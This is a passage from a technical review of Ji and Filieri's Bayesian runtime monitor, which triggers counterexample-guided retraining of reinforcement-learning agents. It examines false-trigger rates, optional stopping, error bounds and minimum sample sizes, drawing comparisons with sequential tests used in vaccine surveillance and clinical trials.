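Ji and Filieri also varied settings on the frozen lake, including the trigger threshold (1, 2 or 10) and the interval between safety checks (500, 1,000 or 2,000). With a threshold of 10, the share of safe episodes fell from 39.6% at the shortest interval to 37.7% at the middle one and 36.8% at the longest. At the longest interval, lowering the threshold to 1 raised the share to 42.0%. At the shortest interval, a threshold of 2 gave 40.7%, only about one percentage point more than a threshold of 10.

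The pattern is what one would expect if more frequent retraining makes the agent safer. With the highest threshold and the longest interval, the method lost most of its advantage over ordinary Q-learning, which had 33.9% safe episodes in the main experiment.

Some of the variation may be due to chance, though. In nine other runs of the sensitivity study, Ji and Filieri varied the penalty size and the number of simulated episodes. The safe share ranged from 40.4% to 45.8%, with no consistent trend as either setting changed. That range is about as wide as the difference between the results for thresholds of 1 and 10 at the longest interval. Still, all three results with a threshold of 10 were below 40.4%, so the threshold probably mattered.

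The rewards followed a less regular pattern. With a threshold of 10, the reward fell from 0.708 at the shortest interval to 0.521 at the longest. A threshold of 1 at the longest interval gave 0.655. Ji and Filieri warn that too much retraining might reduce the reward, although these results do not show this. They say that frequent penalties can make an agent avoid reasonable risks, and that with a very low threshold it may explore only safe regions and never reach its goal.

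The paper does not give the unit of the checking interval, and the unit determines whether the minimum sample size can delay a trigger. If the interval is measured in episodes, the first check comes after 500 episodes at the earliest, so a minimum of 50 never delays a trigger. If it is measured in individual moves, several checks could fall within the first 50 episodes, and the minimum would prevent the monitor from triggering retraining at those checks. The abstract model built after 50 episodes fits the second reading better, unless that run used a shorter interval.

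The sensitivity study compares settings by safety and reward but does not count false triggers. In this system, a false trigger gives the agent extra practice at avoiding danger, which may make it safer. A monitor that triggered retraining at every opportunity could therefore score well on safety. Comparing the Bayesian trigger with retraining on a fixed schedule would show how much the test itself contributes, but Ji and Filieri report no such comparison.

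### The price of a retraining

Finding counterexamples takes most of the effort that Ji and Filieri measured. They used a commercial solver on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory. The next table gives the average solving time, the average number of counterexamples per retraining and the number of simulated episodes for each counterexample. The last two columns are rough totals per retraining, calculated by multiplying these figures and assuming that each solving time is for one counterexample.

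| Environment | Solving time | Counterexamples | Simulated episodes for each | Total solving time | Total simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.08 s | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 300 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 s | 11 | 100 | 8 s | 1,100 |
| HybridGrid | 2.31 s | 19 | 50 | 44 s | 950 |
| MarsRover | 3.87 s | 21 | 50 | 81 s | 1,050 |

The times varied widely. In HybridGrid, the standard deviation was 3.94 seconds, larger than the average. The solver's work depends on the size of the abstract model, which had 149 states in MarsRover and 30 in DiscreteGrid. Ji and Filieri point out that the system can search for counterexamples and run simulations in parallel, and that it could save time by accepting counterexamples slightly larger than the smallest possible.

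In these small environments, a false trigger wastes at most a minute or two of solving time, plus about a thousand short simulations. It would waste more with a larger abstract model, or with a physical machine that has to stand idle while its agent retrains.

### Methods that do not wait for a trigger

Other researchers have used counterexamples or Bayesian estimates without a monitor that decides when to retrain. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes an agent that learns a world model, which is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to simulate sequences of moves for training. Each unsafe state in a sequence adds a cost, which is smaller the further ahead the state lies. If the total is at least the cost of one unsafe state at the very end, the sequence must contain an unsafe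 state and counts as a counterexample. The method then changes the training update so that it does not encourage that behaviour, even if the behaviour earned a high reward.

A counterexample in that method is a single sequence of moves, whereas Ji and Filieri extract a small model that can generate many sequences. Because the penalty is part of ordinary training, the agent needs no separate retraining phase, and there is no retraining decision that could be wrong by chance.

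In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) estimate risk from what the agent has learned about its environment. For each action, they keep a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, over the states the action may lead to. They update these distributions as the agent explores and use them to approximate how risky its way of choosing actions is, and how uncertain that risk is. They aim to limit violations throughout learning, whereas with a count of unsafe episodes, a problem shows up only after several have happened.

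### False triggers after the agent has learned

Ji and Filieri argue that retraining does not stop the agent from eventually finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest possible reward. Q-learning with a finite number of states and actions converges to such a policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Retraining lowers some Q-values but does not exclude any action, and the agent continues to make random moves. They conclude that if one of the highest-reward policies also satisfies the safety requirement, the agent will eventually settle on such a policy and there will be no further reason for the monitor to trigger retraining.

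The argument also depends on the map becoming accurate, since a box that wrongly covers safe states could lead to penalties for harmless actions. Ji and Filieri use a standard result from learning theory to show that the share of misclassified safe states eventually falls below any chosen level with high probability. They acknowledge, however, that a safe passage between two unsafe regions may remain misclassified if it is narrower than the smallest box the system allows. If the best route runs through that passage, retraining will make the agent less likely to find the route, but finding it will always remain possible.

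If every highest-reward policy breaks the safety requirement, exploration keeps raising the Q-values of the most rewarding actions and retraining keeps lowering them. The monitor's triggers are then correct, but the retraining never produces a lasting improvement. Ji and Filieri say that the designer would have to relax the requirement or decide whether reward or safety comes first, for example by limiting how often the system may reuse the same counterexample.

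Ji and Filieri allow for occasional false triggers after the agent has converged. They report that offline phases sometimes still started once agents were mainly following safe policies, and that these could briefly disturb the reward but did not affect convergence in the long run. That seems plausible if false triggers are rare enough for the agent to recover between them. However, the paper gives no limit on how often they may occur. The 1/T error bound in the 2014 paper by Filieri and colleagues does not provide one here, because with T = 1 it allows an error probability of 100%.

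The counterexample search is unlikely to catch a false trigger either, because it checks whether some possible behaviour would exceed the bound, not whether the agent actually behaves that way. Once the map contains a reachable hole in the ice, an agent that deliberately headed for it would almost certainly exceed the bound. The solver can therefore find a counterexample even for an agent that nearly always avoids the hole, and retraining goes ahead.

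How often this happened is unknown. Ji and Filieri mark retraining in their plots by its average episode number across the 10 runs, so readers cannot tell whether any particular trigger was justified. They report no false-trigger rate and no run with a minimum other than 50, so the experiments do not show whether that minimum had the intended effect. An experimenter could measure the false-trigger rate in simulation by stopping the agent from learning at each trigger, running it unchanged for another 2,000 episodes and comparing its unsafe rate with λ. For a rate near 0.2, that many episodes would give an estimate accurate to about two percentage points. Repeating the experiment with different minimums would show how many false triggers each one prevents.

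## Why does repeated checking cause false triggers, and what does the error bound promise?

Checking the evidence after every episode creates many chances for a safe agent to look dangerous, and one is enough to trigger retraining. A theorem limits the total chance of a false trigger across all checks, however long the monitor runs. But the limit applies to an average over all the rates of unsafe behaviour the operators would tolerate, and an agent whose rate is close to the tolerated bound can have a much higher chance of a false trigger than that average.

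### One check and twenty checks

The running example has λ = 0.2 and a uniform prior, and here the monitor triggers when the Bayes factor exceeds 10. An agent with an unsafe rate of exactly 0.2 is still within its bound. If the operators checked it only once, after 20 episodes, the monitor would trigger if at least 8 had been unsafe, which has a 3.2% chance. A monitor that checks after every episode also triggers if the first two episodes are both unsafe, or three of the first five, or four of the first eight, and so on. Its chance of triggering within 20 episodes is 13.9%.

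| True unsafe rate | False trigger, one check after 20 episodes | False trigger, a check after each of 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 13.9% |

Later safe episodes don't undo a trigger. An agent with two unsafe episodes followed by 18 safe ones would easily pass a single check at the end, but a monitor that checks after every episode would have started retraining after the second.

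Successive checks share most of their data, so the risk of a false trigger grows more slowly than it would over 20 independent tests. Most of the risk comes early. For the agent at the bound, the first ten episodes account for 10.5 of the 13.9 percentage points.

Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, simulated experimenters who kept adding observations until a test reached the 5% significance level or they had 25 observations. When there was no effect, the test still reached significance 11.5% of the time.

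With a uniform prior, the monitor's rule is very close to a repeated significance test. This is because the probability of no violation equals the chance of at least k + 1 unsafe episodes in n + 1 episodes when the unsafe rate is exactly λ. A Bayes factor above 10 means posterior odds of a violation above 40, so the monitor triggers whenever that chance falls below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. This cut-off stays the same however often the monitor checks.

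With a lower threshold, false triggers become common. If the Bayes factor only has to exceed 1, one unsafe episode among the first three is enough to trigger retraining. Within ten episodes, the monitor would trigger for 58% of agents at the tolerated rate and 30% of agents at half that rate.

### The 1/T theorem

Zuliani and colleagues proved that, for any prior, their sequential test makes each kind of error with a probability of at most 1/T, where T is the threshold on the Bayes factor. For a monitor that can only trigger or keep counting, only the bound on false triggers matters. With T = 100, that bound is 1%.

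The proof compares how probable the same records are with and without a violation:

1. List every record on which the monitor would trigger, ending each one at the episode that sets it off. Only one of these records can occur in any run, so the chance of a trigger is the sum of their probabilities.
2. Each record on the list has a Bayes factor above T. By the definition of the Bayes factor, its average probability without a violation is therefore less than 1/T times its average probability with one.
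3. Add up both sides over the whole list. The chance of a trigger without a violation is less than 1/T times the chance of a trigger with one.
4. The chance of a trigger with a violation cannot be more than 1, so the chance of a false trigger is less than 1/T.

A monitor with a threshold of 5 and only three episodes to watch has a list of just two records:

| Record | Average probability with a violation | Average probability without one | Bayes factor |
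|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.600 | 0.100 | 6.0 |
| safe, unsafe, unsafe | 0.101 | 0.011 | 8.9 |
| Total | 0.701 | 0.111 | |

The false-trigger probability is 0.111, which is below 0.701/5, or 0.140, and therefore below the theorem's limit of 0.2. It is below the limit because the Bayes factor jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and because some violations go undetected in three episodes.

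The printed proof considers only records of one fixed length, but a sequential test can stop at any length. Listing records of every length, as above, closes this gap. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a shorter proof that covers any stopping rule. If there is no violation, the Bayes factor averages 1 when the test stops. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach T at most one time in T, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

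The theorem applies when T is a threshold on the Bayes factor. If a monitor compares T with the posterior odds instead, the limit on false triggers becomes the prior odds divided by T. The prior odds are 4 in the running example, so a threshold of 100 limits false triggers to 4% rather than 1%. Ji and Filieri set the threshold to 1, which makes the limit at least 100% whether their rule uses the Bayes factor or the posterior odds, so the theorem gives no protection.

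### An average over the safe rates

The probabilities in the proof are averages over the prior. "Without a violation" means that the agent's rate is between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. The theorem limits the average chance of a false trigger across this range, but the chance for an agent with a particular rate may be higher.

The three-episode example shows the difference. An agent with a rate of exactly 0.2 has a 20% chance of an unsafe first episode and a 3.2% chance of one safe episode followed by two unsafe ones. Its chance of a false trigger within three episodes is therefore 23.2%, above the supposed limit of 20%. The average is still 11.1% because the range also includes agents that are almost never unsafe and so almost never set off the monitor.

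Hendriksen and colleagues call this kind of guarantee "semi-frequentist". Like a classical error rate, it describes how often errors occur, but it averages that frequency over a prior. They point out that the distinction disappears if the hypothesis being protected contains a single value, which leaves nothing to average over. The monitor's hypothesis of no violation contains every rate from 0 to λ, so the distinction applies here.

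Still, the average limits the chance of a false trigger for agents that are clearly within the bound. An agent with a higher unsafe rate is at least as likely to set off the monitor as one with a lower rate. If the chance at some rate p is g, it is at least g everywhere between p and 0.2, so those rates contribute at least g × (0.2 − p)/0.2 to the average. Since the average is at most 1/T, g can be at most 0.2/(0.2 − p) times 1/T. The table gives the resulting limits, which hold over any number of episodes.

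| True unsafe rate | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.19 | no limit | 20% | 2% |
| 0.199 | no limit | no limit | 20% |
| 0.2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These are ceilings, and the real chances may be far lower. At a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, the chance of a false trigger over the first 20 episodes was 2.0%, a tenth of the ceiling. The theorem gives useful protection at a moderate threshold for agents at half the tolerated rate λ, but little or none for agents close to λ. Many agents may well be close to it, especially if operators chose λ to match what an agent can achieve in a difficult environment.

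The guarantee also covers only one run of the counters. After a trigger the monitor resets, and the next run has its own 1/T chance of a false trigger.

### What happens exactly at the bound

For an agent with p = λ, no threshold is high enough. A monitor that keeps checking will eventually trigger, with probability 1.

An agent whose rate of unsafe behaviour is exactly at the bound, λ, is expected to produce λn unsafe episodes in n episodes. The observed number minus λn is a random walk whose expected change at each episode is zero. Its typical size grows with the square root of n. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.4√n, which is 4 unsafe episodes after 100 episodes and 40 after 10,000.

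The excess needed to trigger the monitor grows at the same pace. Zuliani and colleagues note that, over a long record, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with variance proportional to 1/n. A fixed threshold on the Bayes factor therefore becomes a fixed number of standard deviations. In the running example, the monitor triggers when the excess passes about 1.97 standard deviations for T = 10, 2.81 for T = 100 and 3.48 for T = 1,000.

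By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem, the highest excursions of a random walk keep returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations, where n is the number of steps. This grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so the walk eventually passes 1.97, 3.48 or any other fixed number of standard deviations.

Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) argue in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* that a test of a simulated system needs a stopping boundary that grows faster than √n. Otherwise, if the test runs for ever, a system exactly at the bound will cross the boundary with probability 1.

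An agent whose true rate is at the bound is certain to set off the monitor eventually, but this can take a very long time. With a threshold of 10, about 4% of such agents that have not set off the monitor by episode 10 do so by episode 20. Because the walk and the boundary both scale with √n, each further doubling of the record adds roughly the same share of the remaining agents. The chance of a false trigger is therefore around 30% after 1,000 episodes, and takes well over 100,000 episodes to reach 50%. For a monitor with a reasonably high threshold, the steady growth of this risk matters more than the eventual certainty of a trigger.

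An agent just below the bound behaves almost like one at the bound for a long time. With a rate of 0.19, the excess falls by an average of 0.01 per episode, and this drift matches the random spread of 0.4√n only after 1,600 episodes. For the first several hundred episodes, the agent's risk of a false trigger is therefore nearly the same as at the bound. With a rate of 0.199, the drift takes 160,000 episodes to match the spread.

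Bayesian tests are known for favouring the simpler hypothesis as data accumulate, which they do when one hypothesis is a single value. If the monitor compared "p is exactly 0.2" with "p is something higher", a long record close to 20% would count more and more strongly for the exact value, because most of the higher rates would fit the record badly. But the monitor compares two ranges that meet at 0.2. Both contain rates extremely close to 0.2 and many rates that fit badly, so neither gains an advantage as the record grows, and the Bayes factor can still cause a false trigger. Tests with a guarantee for every safe rate have to be built differently.

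### The dispute over optional stopping

Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether it harms Bayesian inference. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that it was "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven". The argument revived when psychologists began to recommend Bayes factors to replace significance tests, and it is largely about what counts as harm.

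Rouder judges posterior odds by whether they match how often a hypothesis is true. Among all experiments that end with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, the hypothesis should be true 3.5 times as often as it is false. Rouder checked this by simulating 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of a fixed size. Of the experiments that ended with odds near 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6.

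Rouder then let each simulated experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. The distribution of the odds changed shape, with clumps at the stopping points. The odds still matched the actual frequencies, although earlier critics had taken such distortions as proof of bias. They also matched when the effect size varied from one experiment to the next according to the prior. Rouder concluded that researchers could stop when they liked and still interpret the odds in the usual way.

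De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept these results but object to how the simulations produce the data. Rouder draws each true effect from the same prior that the analysis uses, so the prior is correct by construction. In practice, most people choose a prior because it is standard or convenient. De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with a common Bayesian test and a fixed true effect, in which a fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. The stated odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much more inaccurate with optional stopping. When the experiment stopped early, they were on average considerably higher than the actual odds.

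De Heide and Grünwald tested whether people who use the standard Beta(½, ½) prior believe it by offering several of them a bet. Filieri and colleagues also suggest this prior as a default. The bet concerned a coin with an unknown chance of heads. It would pay 11 cents if that chance was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and cost 100 cents if it was within 0.01 of one-half. Most declined, although anyone who believed the prior should have accepted, because it makes the extreme values about ten times as likely as the middle ones.

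The same objection applies to a runtime monitor. Suppose nine in ten of an operator's agents have an unsafe rate of 0.1 and the rest have a rate of 0.4. Among agents whose first episode is unsafe, 69% are within the bound of 0.2. Under the uniform prior, that probability is 4%. Correcting the prior odds of a violation to 1 to 9 raises it to 60%, which is still too low because the uniform prior also assumes violating agents have, on average, much higher rates than 0.4.

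Harm can also mean more false alarms, as it does for classical statisticians. De Heide and Grünwald note that early Bayesian defences of optional stopping against this harm covered only hypotheses with a single value. For hypotheses that contain a range of values, the error limit still holds in special cases, such as a standard Bayesian version of the t-test. In that test, changing the unit of measurement leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, and a suitable prior makes the limit hold for every value of the unknown spread. Yes-or-no data with an unknown rate have no such symmetry, so a rate monitor cannot rely on this exception.

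Hendriksen and colleagues separate three claims that both sides had been making under one name:

- The posterior odds depend only on the data and not on the rule for stopping. This holds for any prior fixed in advance.
- The odds match actual frequencies, averaged over the prior. This is the property that Rouder simulated.
- The chance of a false alarm is at most 1/T, again averaged over the prior.

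All three are theorems, so the disagreement is about their practical value. For exploratory research, Hendriksen and colleagues treat the first two as sanity checks and say the third may not matter much. When a decision has serious consequences and the prior was chosen partly for convenience, they would want error limits that hold for every possible value.

Retraining decisions belong in the second group. An operator who has to deal with each false trigger needs to know how often they will occur with the agents actually running, and a uniform prior poorly describes agents trained to be safe. Rouder's result does help in one respect, because the calculation needs no correction for the number of times the monitor has looked. An operator with good evidence about how unsafe rates vary across similar agents could therefore build a prior from that evidence and trust the resulting odds.

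### Wald's test and the indifference region

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, gives no guarantees for rates close to the bound. The test compares two rates, and its user will accept either answer when the true rate lies between them. This range is called the indifference region.

With a bound of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, the test compares a rate of 0.15 with a rate of 0.25. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each unsafe episode multiplies the ratio by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each safe episode multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. To keep the probability of each type of error to about 5%, the test reports a violation when the ratio reaches 19 and no violation when it falls to 1/19.

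The error limits hold for each rate outside the indifference region, not just on average across rates. An agent with a rate of 0.15 or less has at most about a 5% chance of a false verdict of violation. Inside the region, errors can be much more frequent. An agent at exactly 0.2 averages four safe episodes for each unsafe one, which is about the number needed to cancel the unsafe episode's effect on the ratio. The ratio therefore has almost no tendency to move either way, and the two verdicts are about equally likely.

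Wald's test also reacts less strongly to the first few episodes. It needs six unsafe episodes in a row to reach a ratio of 19, while the Bayes factor with a uniform prior passes 19 after two. Under that prior, violating agents are unsafe 60% of the time on average, so they are much more likely to produce two unsafe episodes in a row than an agent at 25%.

Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates when the true rate is one of the two being compared. Zuliani and colleagues point out that it loses this advantage when the true rate may lie anywhere, and can then take many more observations than a test with a fixed sample size. They present the Bayesian test's lack of an indifference region as a strength.

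But the Bayesian test has such a region in practice, though nobody chooses it. By the ceilings calculated earlier, a threshold of 100 in the running example limits false triggers to 5% only for agents with a rate of 0.16 or below. Between 0.16 and 0.2, the theorem gives weaker limits or none. With Wald's test, operators must specify the corresponding region in advance, so they know where it is.

### How the tests compare close to the bound

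Reijsbergen and colleagues sorted the tests in statistical model checking by what goes wrong when the true probability is close to the bound. Some tests, including Wald's, give too many wrong answers. Others, such as those that draw a fixed number of samples and compute a confidence interval, often end without an answer. The rest keep their error limits and always reach an answer, but can need an enormous number of samples.

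No model-checking tool yet included a test of the last kind, so Reijsbergen and colleagues adapted two. The stopping boundary grows roughly as n^(3/4) in the Azuma test and roughly as √(n log n) in the Darling–Robbins test. Both boundaries grow faster than √n, as the argument about agents at the bound requires.

They ran each test 1,000 times on simulated yes-or-no data, aiming for 95% correct answers. One of their cases matches the running example almost exactly, with a bound of 0.2 and a true probability of 0.21. Every test needs one more setting. For Wald's test, it is the margin on each side of the bound, and for the fixed-sample test, it is the smallest difference the test should reliably detect. For the last two tests, it is only a guess at the true difference, and it affects their speed but not their accuracy. The table shows the results when this setting is ten times too large and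 when it is exactly right.

| Test | Setting 0.1: correct | Setting 0.1: average samples | Setting 0.01: correct | Setting 0.01: average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's | 66% | 34 | 95% | 2,140 |
| Fixed sample, normal approximation | 11% (87% no answer) | 189 | 94% (6% no answer) | 17,100 |
| Azuma | 100% | 1,130,000 | 100% | 38,600 |
| Darling–Robbins | 100% | 194,000 | 100% | 170,000 |

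With too wide a margin, Wald's test reached a decision quickly but was wrong a third of the time. When the bound was 0.5 and the true probability was 0.501, the test with the same margin was correct 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The Darling–Robbins test was correct every time even in this case, but it needed more than 20 million samples.

The tests differ less in the number of samples they need when the true probability is further from the bound. When the true probability was 0.6 and the bound was 0.5, Wald's test with a matching margin needed 37 samples on average, the Azuma test 380, and the Darling–Robbins test 1,170.

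Reijsbergen and colleagues left the Bayesian test out of these comparisons, noting that its prior affects its correctness as well as its efficiency. But the test's boundary grows only as √n, so by their argument it also gives too many wrong answers near the bound.

Wald's test needed 2,140 samples. For an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.21, those samples would be real episodes, and about 450 of them would be unsafe. An agent at 0.19, on the other side of the limit, is about as hard to classify. A few dozen episodes are too few to tell the two agents apart reliably, whatever threshold the monitor uses.

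## What does a minimum sample size fix, and what does it cost?

A minimum sample size prevents the monitor from triggering until it has seen a set number of episodes. This removes false triggers caused by a short run of bad luck at the start, but it also lets an agent that exceeds its bound keep running until the minimum is reached. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the tolerated bound, the trigger threshold and what the minimum counts.

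### The triggers it removes

Suppose that λ = 0.2, the prior is uniform, and the monitor checks after every episode and triggers when the Bayes factor exceeds 1. With no minimum sample size, one unsafe episode among the first three is enough to trigger it. An agent with a true rate of 0.1, half the bound, has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, chance of a false trigger in those three episodes. Over the first 50 episodes, the chance is about 32%, so most of that risk comes in the first three, where even a short minimum would remove it.

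A monitor that compares the posterior odds with 1 cannot work without a minimum sample size, because the prior odds of 4 to 1 are already above 1. One safe episode lowers them only to 1.8 to 1, so a monitor that checks after the first episode will trigger whether or not that episode was safe.

### The first check after 50 episodes

After 50 episodes, the minimum Ji and Filieri used, the posterior odds exceed 1 only if at least 10 episodes were unsafe, and the Bayes factor exceeds 1 only if at least 13 were. The table gives the chance of a false trigger at the first check, and the approximate chance of ever getting one if the monitor then checks after every episode.

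| True unsafe rate | Posterior odds above 1, at episode 50 | Posterior odds above 1, ever | Bayes factor above 1, at episode 50 | Bayes factor above 1, ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 21% | 37% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 56% | certain | 19% | certain |

Under either rule, the minimum sample size protects an agent well if its unsafe rate is half the bound, but much less if its rate is close to the bound. When a compliant agent's rate is exactly at the bound of 0.2, a monitor that uses the posterior odds is more likely than not to retrain it at the first check. The chance of a false trigger by episode 200 is more than 80% with the posterior odds and about 50% with the Bayes factor. On Ji and Filieri's frozen lake, where the bound λ was 0.35 and 18 unsafe episodes in 50 were enough to trigger retraining, an agent at the bound had a 49% chance of a false trigger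 at the first check.

A longer minimum doesn't solve this. If the monitor waits for 100 episodes and compares the posterior odds with 1, it triggers retraining at the first check if at least 20 episodes were unsafe. The chance of a false trigger at that check falls from 21% to 11% for an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.15, but only from 56% to 54% for an agent at the bound. However long the record is, the odds for an agent at the bound favour a violation about half the time, and only a higher threshold makes this less frequent.

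### What the wait costs

If a monitor must observe at least 50 episodes before it can trigger, an agent with a true unsafe rate of 0.4 will have 20 unsafe episodes on average before then. Without the minimum, a monitor that required a Bayes factor above 1 would trigger on this agent within three episodes 78% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.9 would average 45 unsafe episodes before the first check, so the minimum allows the most unsafe episodes when the agent is most dangerous.

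The long wait does make the first check reliable for agents far above the bound. If an agent's rate of unsafe behaviour is 0.4, the Bayes factor exceeds 1 at episode 50 almost 99% of the time. At a rate of 0.25, which also violates the bound, it exceeds 1 only 49% of the time.

Part of the wait for a minimum sample size is unnecessary. Thall, Simon and Estey (1995), in *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring Designs for Single-Arm Clinical Trials with Multiple Outcomes*, describe trials in which every patient receives the same experimental treatment and doctors stop if too many suffer harm. Monitoring begins once the trial reaches a minimum number of patients. But they advise stopping at once if the harm already observed guarantees a later stop, even if every patient still awaiting a result does well.

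*Logistics of Running a Multc Trial*, a note from the MD Anderson cancer centre on software for such trials, gives an example with a minimum of five patients. The trial stops after five patients if three have had toxic reactions. If the first three all have toxic reactions, the trial is already certain to stop, but the software still applies the rule only after the fifth patient. The people running the trial decide whether to stop sooner.

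A runtime monitor could apply the same shortcut. With a minimum of 50 episodes and a threshold of 1 on the posterior odds, the tenth unsafe episode makes a trigger at episode 50 certain. An agent with an unsafe rate of 0.4 reaches its tenth after 25 episodes on average, and one with a rate of 0.9 after about 11. Retraining them then, rather than at episode 50, would prevent about 10 unsafe episodes for the first agent and 35 for the second. It would add no false triggers, because every run stopped early would have ended in a trigger at episode 50.

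### Why 50 is too few for a small bound

Suppose the operators tolerate only one unsafe episode in a thousand. An agent whose unsafe rate is exactly at that bound has a 95% chance of completing 50 episodes without an unsafe one, and even an agent at ten times the bound has a 61% chance. A first check after 50 episodes therefore provides very little information about either agent.

The two trigger rules then make opposite errors. With a uniform prior, 50 safe episodes leave the posterior odds at 19 to 1 in favour of a violation, so a monitor that triggers when those odds exceed 1 will retrain an agent with a perfect record. A monitor that requires a Bayes factor above 1 needs at least two unsafe episodes in 50 to trigger retraining, and an agent whose unsafe rate is ten times the bound has only a 9% chance of producing that many.

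Fifty episodes are more informative at λ = 0.2 because an agent at the bound would have about 10 unsafe ones. At λ = 0.001, the monitor would have to wait for 10,000 episodes to get the same expected count. An agent at ten times the bound would have about 100 unsafe episodes in that time.

### Counting unsafe episodes instead

Operators can set the minimum as a number of unsafe episodes rather than a total number of episodes. The total required then depends on the agent's unsafe rate. If the minimum is four unsafe episodes, an agent with an unsafe rate of 0.001 takes 4,000 episodes on average to reach it, while an agent with a rate of 0.01 takes 400.

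The next table compares the two kinds of minimum in the running example, with a Bayes factor threshold of 1. The last column gives the average number of unsafe episodes before a trigger when the agent's rate is 0.4.

| Minimum | False trigger within 50 episodes, rate 0.1 | False trigger within 50 episodes, rate 0.2 | Unsafe episodes before a trigger, rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32% | 71% | under 2 |
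| 4 unsafe episodes | 6% | 52% | a little over 4 |
| 50 episodes | 0.1% | 19% | about 20 |

Requiring four unsafe episodes before retraining can trigger removes about four-fifths of the false triggers for an agent whose unsafe rate is half the bound, but a dangerous agent will have two or three more unsafe episodes before it is retrained. The requirement prevents few false triggers for an agent at the bound, because that agent will soon have four unsafe episodes anyway.

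With a threshold of 10, a minimum of four unsafe episodes cuts the chance of a false trigger within 20 episodes from 2.0% to 0.7% at a rate of 0.1, and from 13.9% to 10.2% at the bound. The higher threshold already prevents most early false triggers, so the minimum has less effect.

### Vaccine surveillance

Researchers who monitor approved vaccines and drugs face a similar choice. They want to detect a harmful product quickly, but one illness among the first recipients may be a coincidence. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, compared a minimum number of harmful events with a delayed start. They worked with methods from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that analyses health records every week.

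The project uses a variant of Wald's test called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. The test compares the expected rate of harm with whichever higher rate best fits the data so far, so its users don't have to choose the higher rate themselves. Surveillance runs up to a preset size, and the test's threshold keeps the total chance of a false signal over that period at 5%. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes MaxSPRT as a common method for this work.

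Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the threshold for each minimum. Ruling out signals from the first few events leaves more of the allowed 5% false-signal rate for later, so the test can then use a lower threshold. In surveillance that ends once 20 events would be expected with a harmless product, requiring at least four events lowers the threshold for the log likelihood ratio from 3.63 to 3.18. Some earlier users had required two or three events without adjusting the threshold. Their false-signal rates fell below 5%, but a lower threshold could have detected real problems sooner.

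The table shows some exact results for surveillance of that length. Power is the chance of detecting a product that doubles the risk. The time to a signal is measured by the number of events expected by then if the product were harmless.

| Rule | Power, risk doubled | Time to signal, risk doubled | Time to signal, tenfold risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 92.1% | 6.96 | 0.28 |
| at least 3 events | 93.6% | 6.62 | 0.33 |
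| at least 6 events | 94.8% | 6.57 | 0.60 |
| at least 10 events | 95.7% | 6.96 | 1.00 |
| start after 3 expected events | 95.2% | 7.06 | 3.00 |
| start after 10 expected events | 96.9% | 10.83 | 10.00 |

When the risk is doubled, requiring a minimum of three or six events improves both power and speed. A delayed start also increases power, but it can allow many more events before the signal when the product is dangerous. With a tenfold risk, waiting for 10 expected events means about 100 actual events occur first, compared with about three with no minimum.

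The last row is the closest match to Ji and Filieri's rule, because an agent whose unsafe rate is exactly at a bound of 0.2 would average 10 unsafe episodes in 50. A rate of 0.2 cannot rise tenfold, but an agent with a smaller bound could exceed that bound tenfold.

Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events, or four if a single number is needed. They find no reason to delay the start deliberately. A delay slightly shortened the time to a signal when the risk was only 1.5 times normal and surveillance was very long, but a minimum number of events did just as well.

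The minimum varies in practice. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly testing that required only one case before starting.

Kulldorff and Silva's main finding should carry over to a runtime monitor, because it depends on dangerous products producing harmful events quickly, as dangerous agents do. Their numbers may not carry over, because vaccine surveillance has a fixed end, which lets them choose a threshold that keeps the total probability of a false signal at 5%. A monitor with no fixed end has no such total from which to set a threshold.

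### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Early cancer trials use almost the same calculation as the monitor. Doctors update a Beta distribution for the probability of a toxic reaction and stop the trial if that probability is likely to exceed a limit. Peter Thall and Richard Simon's *Practical Bayesian guidelines for phase IIB clinical trials* (1994) describes how to monitor such trials continuously, with bounds on the sample size.

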